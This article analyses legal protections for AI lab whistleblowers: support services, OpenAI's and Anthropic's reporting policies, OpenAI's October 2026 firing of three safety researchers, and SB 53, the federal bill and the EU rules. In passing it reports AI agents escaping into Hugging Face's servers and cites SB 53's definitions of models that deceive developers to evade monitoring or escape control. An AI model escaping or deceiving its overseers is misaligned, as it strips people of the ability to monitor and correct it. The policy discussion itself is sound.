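Advocates have also built services for insiders who have no lawyer like Tye to call. Third Opinion, run by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), is meant for people who have seen something troubling but can't tell how serious it is. They anonymously send a question that reveals no company secrets, and AIWI looks for independent experts who can answer it. An engineer might ask whether it is normal to let staff use a new model before certain safety tests are complete.

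This reproduces an early and easily forgotten part of Haugen's support: someone to think with. She told Cadwalladr that when she first went to Horwitz, she knew some things for sure and they had to piece others together. But Horwitz could see the documents, whereas an expert who doesn't see them can't answer a general question in much detail. At a lab where few people know about a project, even the question may reveal who is asking.

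Psst offers what it calls a digital safe. A worker deposits an encrypted account of a concern, and Psst can match it with a similar one from someone else at the same employer. The service reproduces the legal help that Haugen had before she went public, and adds matching. Haugen acted alone and compensated by collecting the work of many colleagues. Two people who independently report the same problem are more credible and less isolated than one. However, a match may never come. If only six people know about a dangerous test result, a second deposit is unlikely, and if one does arrive, the company has a very short list of suspects.

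Legal defence grants provide the simplest part of the support Haugen had, the money. A fund that is large enough and raises its money in advance can also support a case that has to stay secret, as Haugen's did. None of these services by itself provides the press handling and meetings with officials that made Haugen so effective after she went public.

### Reporting inside the labs

The labs would prefer staff to raise problems internally first, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have made promises to those who do. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, five months after the dispute over exit agreements, and expanded it in January 2026. The policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies such as the SEC. AIWI's main criticisms are that the protection may not be legally binding and that the policy does not clearly separate investigations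 from the legal department, human resources and executives.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's reporting channels run through the legal team that would also have to defend the company. AIWI adds that OpenAI does not rule out using attorney-client privilege to keep an investigation out of court. This concern is realistic because Meta cited the same privilege when it tried to withhold parts of the staff chat about Mosseri's slides.

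Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to publish its whistleblowing procedure but made a clearer promise about contracts. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for handling dangerous AI capabilities, Anthropic committed to an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of those rules and ruled out non-disparagement clauses that would stop people from raising safety concerns. According to AIWI, as of January 2026 Anthropic had shared details of its whistleblowing policy and promised to publish the full text, while OpenAI was the only major AI company that had already published its policy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating that non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google got 7, and Meta and xAI got 0.

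Published rules do not show whether anyone uses the reporting channel or what happens to the reports. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, wants companies to publish those figures too, but OpenAI had not committed to doing so when he spoke to Transformer in late 2025. One company, which Koch did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get the rules published.

An internal reporting channel also does not ensure that executives listen. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress that gives this account, citing the New York Times. Facebook's researchers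 met a similar response when they proposed fixes.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). On 8 October the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, posted a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). They feared that how the company had talked about their dismissals would discourage colleagues from speaking openly about safety.

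OpenAI replied the next day that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what they had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers gave more specific accounts. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable to the people who monitor it. He says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes.

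*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a 2026 commentary by Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch, includes Wang's account and Balesni's account of the reason he was given. Scorah co-founded Psst and Koch runs AIWI, so both have an interest in showing that whistleblowers need help. But they also point out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord on 29 September, under which companies would work with an outside auditor or evaluator. If Korbak's account is right, the dismissals weaken the audits that Haugen recommends, because auditors depend on employees who feel safe talking to them.

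Later reports were less favourable to the researchers. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Achiam's objection was about this kind of information. The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Disappearing messages prove little, since many careful people use them routinely, but they can erase the record that would settle the dispute. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

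OpenAI had already had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, reportedly for leaking. Aschenbrenner said, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounted in *OpenAI #8*, that he had sent the board a memo about weak security, and that the company told him the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning.

It is doubtful that Korbak, Wang and Balesni were whistleblowers before OpenAI fired them. Haugen decided to expose her employer, took legal advice and gathered evidence. The three researchers say they were doing their jobs, and OpenAI says they broke its rules on information. Neither account includes a report to a regulator. Their case resembles Haugen's mainly in that they went public under their own names after they were fired.

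Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, nevertheless called them "apparent whistleblowers" in a letter to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight is in place. They requested answers by 13 November, but a letter cannot compel a company to respond. The lawmakers said OpenAI had replied to an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August without mentioning the two employees' warnings. Facebook had similarly left its research out of its reply to two senators in 2021.

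## Which laws would protect a disclosure from an AI lab

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone broke the law, but much of what worries AI lab staff is legal. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose new model can, with a little coaxing, plan and carry out cyberattacks. The company's own evaluators expect such attacks to cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that staff think anyone could bypass, and misrepresents the test results in public. A prosecutor might find a crime in this after a disaster, but if an employee quietly told a government agency beforehand, the company could fire them and they would have no clear legal claim.

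Some workers are already protected when they report dangers that break no law, including federal employees, railway workers who report hazardous conditions, and private-sector staff in New York. But no general federal law gives private-sector staff this protection, and until 2026 California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, protected most private-sector staff only if they reported a violation of law.

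### The SEC route for a private company

Haugen brought social harms under securities law by alleging that Facebook had misled investors about them. Staff at private AI labs can try the same approach, because the ban on securities fraud also covers private funding rounds. The SEC charged Theranos with fraud in 2018 although its shares had never traded on an exchange. Dodd-Frank's protection from retaliation also covers employees of unlisted companies. But a lab that openly warns investors about the dangers of its models is harder to accuse of misleading them than Facebook was.

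Rule 21F-17 binds private companies too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up SEC whistleblower rewards. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported on a letter in which whistleblowers made a similar accusation against OpenAI and asked the SEC to investigate. They said the company's agreements:

- made staff waive those rewards
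- required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities
- contained non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork. That is only a partial answer, since a contract can breach the rule even if it never stopped anyone from making a disclosure, as the KBR case showed. No SEC penalty over the agreements is publicly known. A penalty would have done little for the Right to Warn signatories, since most of what they wanted to say was not meant for the SEC.

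Sarbanes-Oxley's protection, unlike Dodd-Frank's, depends mainly on the company's status. The law applies once a company has registered a class of securities or has to file regular reports with the SEC. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which is listed, so its American staff are already covered. But DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and courts have mostly refused to extend the law to people who work abroad. Anthropic filed an amended registration statement for a share offering in November 2026, but its duty to report begins only when the registration takes effect. Sarbanes-Oxley would then protect an Anthropic employee who reported suspected fraud on investors only to a manager, which Dodd-Frank does not. OpenAI's staff would gain the same protection if the company listed. A listing also gives whistleblowers more company statements to check for fraud, because a listed company has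 to describe its business and risks to investors regularly and in detail.

### Three sets of rules written for AI or extended to it

California's SB 53 and the European rules are in force. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees for breaches of law only | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others with a work-related link |
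| What | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could allow theft of advanced AI | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose |
| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues able to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues able to act | The employer, national authorities or the EU's AI Office; the public under certain conditions |
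| Remedy | Damages, court orders, legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees | Interim relief and compensation through national courts |

### What SB 53 counts as a catastrophe

How much SB 53 protects an employee depends on its definitions. The text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a model that injures someone after its developer loses control of it, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

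A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
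- it evades the control of its developer or user

Bullock and Arnold's imaginary model would probably fall outside this definition. Tens of millions of dollars is far below the threshold, and a person who persuades a model to carry out an attack is directing it. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, confirms that the law excludes crimes a human directs, however large. The escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's servers is closer to what the law describes, but an engineer who had foreseen it would have needed reasonable cause to expect damage above the threshold.

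Staff can also report a breach of SB 53 itself, which will probably matter more in practice. A large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. LawAI explains that employees in any job can report such breaches to a government agency under California's older whistleblower law. They don't have to predict how many people might die. They can compare what the company publicly promised with what it did, much as Haugen's lawyers did.

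The San Francisco Public Press traced how the bill's protections narrowed between 2 and 5 September 2025. Earlier drafts protected contractors, board members and all employees, and an expert panel convened by the governor recommended covering contractors and third parties. When the paper asked Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, about the changes, he could not recall the details. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy had backed early drafts but criticised the narrowed version.

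The paper is right that the law became narrower, but it overstates the damage in concluding that SB 53 protects people only after harm has occurred. The statute covers foreseeable risks, and a company can breach its own framework long before anyone gets hurt. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy made a better criticism when she said an employee would need a crystal ball. The law requires only reasonable cause to believe, not proof, but few engineers could say confidently whether a new danger would kill 40 people or 60.

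Large developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must send whoever files a report monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. This is stronger than a voluntary hotline because executives can't hide reports from the board. But LawAI warns that companies may be able to work out who used the channel, and that the law does not explicitly forbid them to try.

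If the company retaliates, the rules on proof help the employee. The employee has to show that reporting contributed to the punishment, and the company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a case that shows why this matters. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and an outsider can't tell who is right. SB 53 would probably not have helped her, though, because such child-safety problems are not catastrophic risks under its definition.

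The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, but that is trivial for a large lab, and a lawsuit by the employee is the bigger threat.

### The federal bill and its chances

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which the Republican U.S. senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with senators from both parties, would protect someone who reasonably believes that a company has failed "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths. Staff could not sign these rights away, and a company could not force them into arbitration, as Meta did with Wynn-Williams. They would start with a complaint to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court and ask for a jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. The deadline for the initial complaint looks short, because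 the bill borrows its procedure from the aviation whistleblower law, which gives people 90 days.

Unlike SB 53, the bill does not require labs to set up an internal channel. Unlike Dodd-Frank, it offers no rewards.

Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The original bill already covered contractors, though they credit the amendment with adding them. The original was still in committee in July, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

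A rival proposal, the Great American AI Act, could protect AI staff under federal law but weaken their protections in California. This bipartisan House draft has its own whistleblower protections and would restrict some state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California's SB 53 yields wherever federal law overrides it, so the fate of its whistleblower rules could depend on the final wording of the federal bill. Congress has been slow to act on AI bills in any case. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

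### The European rules

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has applied the general Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to breaches of the act, instead of creating separate whistleblower rules for AI. The directive covers far more people than SB 53, including relatives who might face retaliation in their own jobs. An employer that punishes someone for whatever reason after they report a breach has to prove that the report wasn't the reason.

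In November 2025 the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, opened an encrypted online tool for reports. People can use it in any official EU language and can stay anonymous even when they answer follow-up questions.

The EU Whistleblower Directive still requires a link to a breach of law, but the AI Act creates more duties that a lab can breach. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A danger may therefore be evidence of a breach in Europe even if it isn't in California.

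### A hypothetical engineer

Suppose a large AI lab in San Francisco has published a safety policy, as SB 53 requires, promising to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. An engineer there believes that managers stopped the test halfway to meet a release date, and reports this to California's attorney general.

SB 53 is well suited to an engineer who reports that managers cut a test short, because a lab breaches the law by failing to follow its published policy. The engineer needs reasonable cause to believe that the policy required a full test and that managers shortened it. If the policy's wording lets managers shorten tests at their discretion, it may require very little. An engineer who works on safety can use SB 53's own protection, while one who maintains databases can rely on California's older whistleblower law.

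The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Sayidali and colleagues call the strongest proposal, would help this engineer less if Congress passed it. It covers violations of federal law, so a violation of SB 53, a state law, would not count. The engineer would instead have to argue that the lab had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger. But a test that stops halfway may show only that nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. The argument would be much stronger if the first half of the test had produced alarming results.

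If the lab offers the model in Europe, the engineer could also report through the AI Office's tool. European rules would probably offer little protection against dismissal in San Francisco, so the engineer would rely mainly on anonymity. A colleague employed in Dublin could also rely on the directive.

The SEC has no obvious role unless the lab cited its safety policy to investors when it raised money. If it did, the engineer could report a possible fraud to the SEC, gain Dodd-Frank's protection and perhaps earn a reward. Breaking a promise that was honest when made is not necessarily fraud, but repeating the promise after stopping the test would look much more like fraud. If the lab's shares were registered, Sarbanes-Oxley would protect the engineer even for telling only a manager or a member of Congress.

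If the engineer were an independent contractor, neither California law would apply unless a court decided that the contractor was really an employee. LawAI notes that labs often hire contractors for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The California laws therefore exclude some of the people most likely to notice an unfinished test. The federal bill and the EU directive would both cover contractors. The SEC accepts tips from anyone, but Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation concerns employment, so a contractor who lost work would have a harder case.

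Finally, the engineer might give the test records to a newspaper. SB 53 and the federal bill, like Sarbanes-Oxley, do not protect disclosures to the press, so an American engineer would be as exposed as Haugen was. The EU directive protects public disclosure if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if the person reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent danger.

### Trade secrets, security and discipline

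The labs' main objection concerns trade secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors took seriously the labs' wish to protect them. He also said that protecting too many people would lead to more people using the law unfairly against companies.

SB 53 addresses the risk to trade secrets and security mainly by limiting who receives a report. It also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, and the attorney general must weigh those risks before passing a report on. Given those limits, the case for excluding contractors is weak, because a contractor who tells the attorney general about a shortened test reveals no more than an employee would. Excluding contractors does, however, reduce the number of people who can sue.

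Bullock and Arnold defend the federal bill on similar grounds. It protects only reports to officials or inside the company, so it does not protect a disgruntled employee who gives secrets to a competitor. But the officials include every member of Congress, and the Constitution lets members repeat in debate what they have heard. That is a risk if the secret is how to get past a model's safeguards. The bill also protects only a "lawful act", without settling when an employee may take documents. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act already protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not mention dangers that break no law.

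Of these laws, the EU directive deals most directly with trade secrets. People who report a breach are not liable for revealing trade secrets if they had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to expose it. On that basis, someone could hand over the log of an unfinished test, but would struggle to justify handing over the instructions for training the model.

*New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, raises a different security concern. If the US Defense Department adopted both broad reporting of AI vulnerabilities and whistleblower protections, contractors might hesitate to show it unfinished models. This concern is mainly an argument against broad reporting duties, since a ban on retaliation doesn't require anyone to report.

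Managers may also worry that an employee who expects to be fired will file a report to protect their job. SB 53 leaves companies free to discipline people for unrelated conduct, and the EU directive requires penalties for knowingly false reports. But SB 53 requires a company to prove its reason by clear and convincing evidence, as the federal bill would. That standard is demanding, and a company with poor records could lose even if its reason was genuine. These rules exist for disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026, in which each side gives a different reason for the decision. If the three researchers had first made a protected report, OpenAI would have had to prove its reason in court.

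### Thirty earlier cases and a proposal for an AI office

Legal protection is useful only if people trust it enough to come forward. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked for what had encouraged or deterred past whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support organisation. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. For each case, they spent between 90 minutes and three hours filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work.

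Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, a range given because the sources did not always make clear whether it had occurred. Employers unjustly fired 20% to 30%, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of roughly half but helped those of at least 17%. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation, and at least 83% eventually went outside it.

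At least 87% of the whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. A third or more also had a grudge, so mixed motives are normal and are little help in judging whether a report is true. Only four people, or 13%, are known to have sought anonymity, and all four got it, though two later lost it.

These percentages are a poor guide to what an AI engineer should expect. The lists over-represent famous successes, as AIWI's collection does, and probably miss many anonymous sources. Retaliation may make a case newsworthy, which would push up the retaliation rate. More than 40% of the cases involved governments, and the most common field was intelligence. Beri and Baker acknowledge the bias towards fame and success, and think it largely explains the low anonymity figure. They are more confident about moral motives because a separate study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers found something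 similar.

One proposal would create a dedicated government office for AI whistleblowers. The office would accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, protect identities with strong cybersecurity, and advise people unsure whether what they have seen is a violation. Employers would be forbidden to retaliate, and people facing threats of violence could get witness protection. The office would also need enough staff to sort good tips from bad. In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people.

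Beri and Baker also want the office to pay rewards, possibly a larger share than the SEC's 10% to 30%, because AI staff may give up very lucrative careers. The evidence for rewards comes mostly from other research, since only four people in their sample used a legal process that could have paid them. Such rewards also depend on large fines, and SB 53 caps its civil penalties at $1 million per violation. A 30% share would be at most $300,000 per violation, while Kokotajlo risked equity worth at least $1.7 million.
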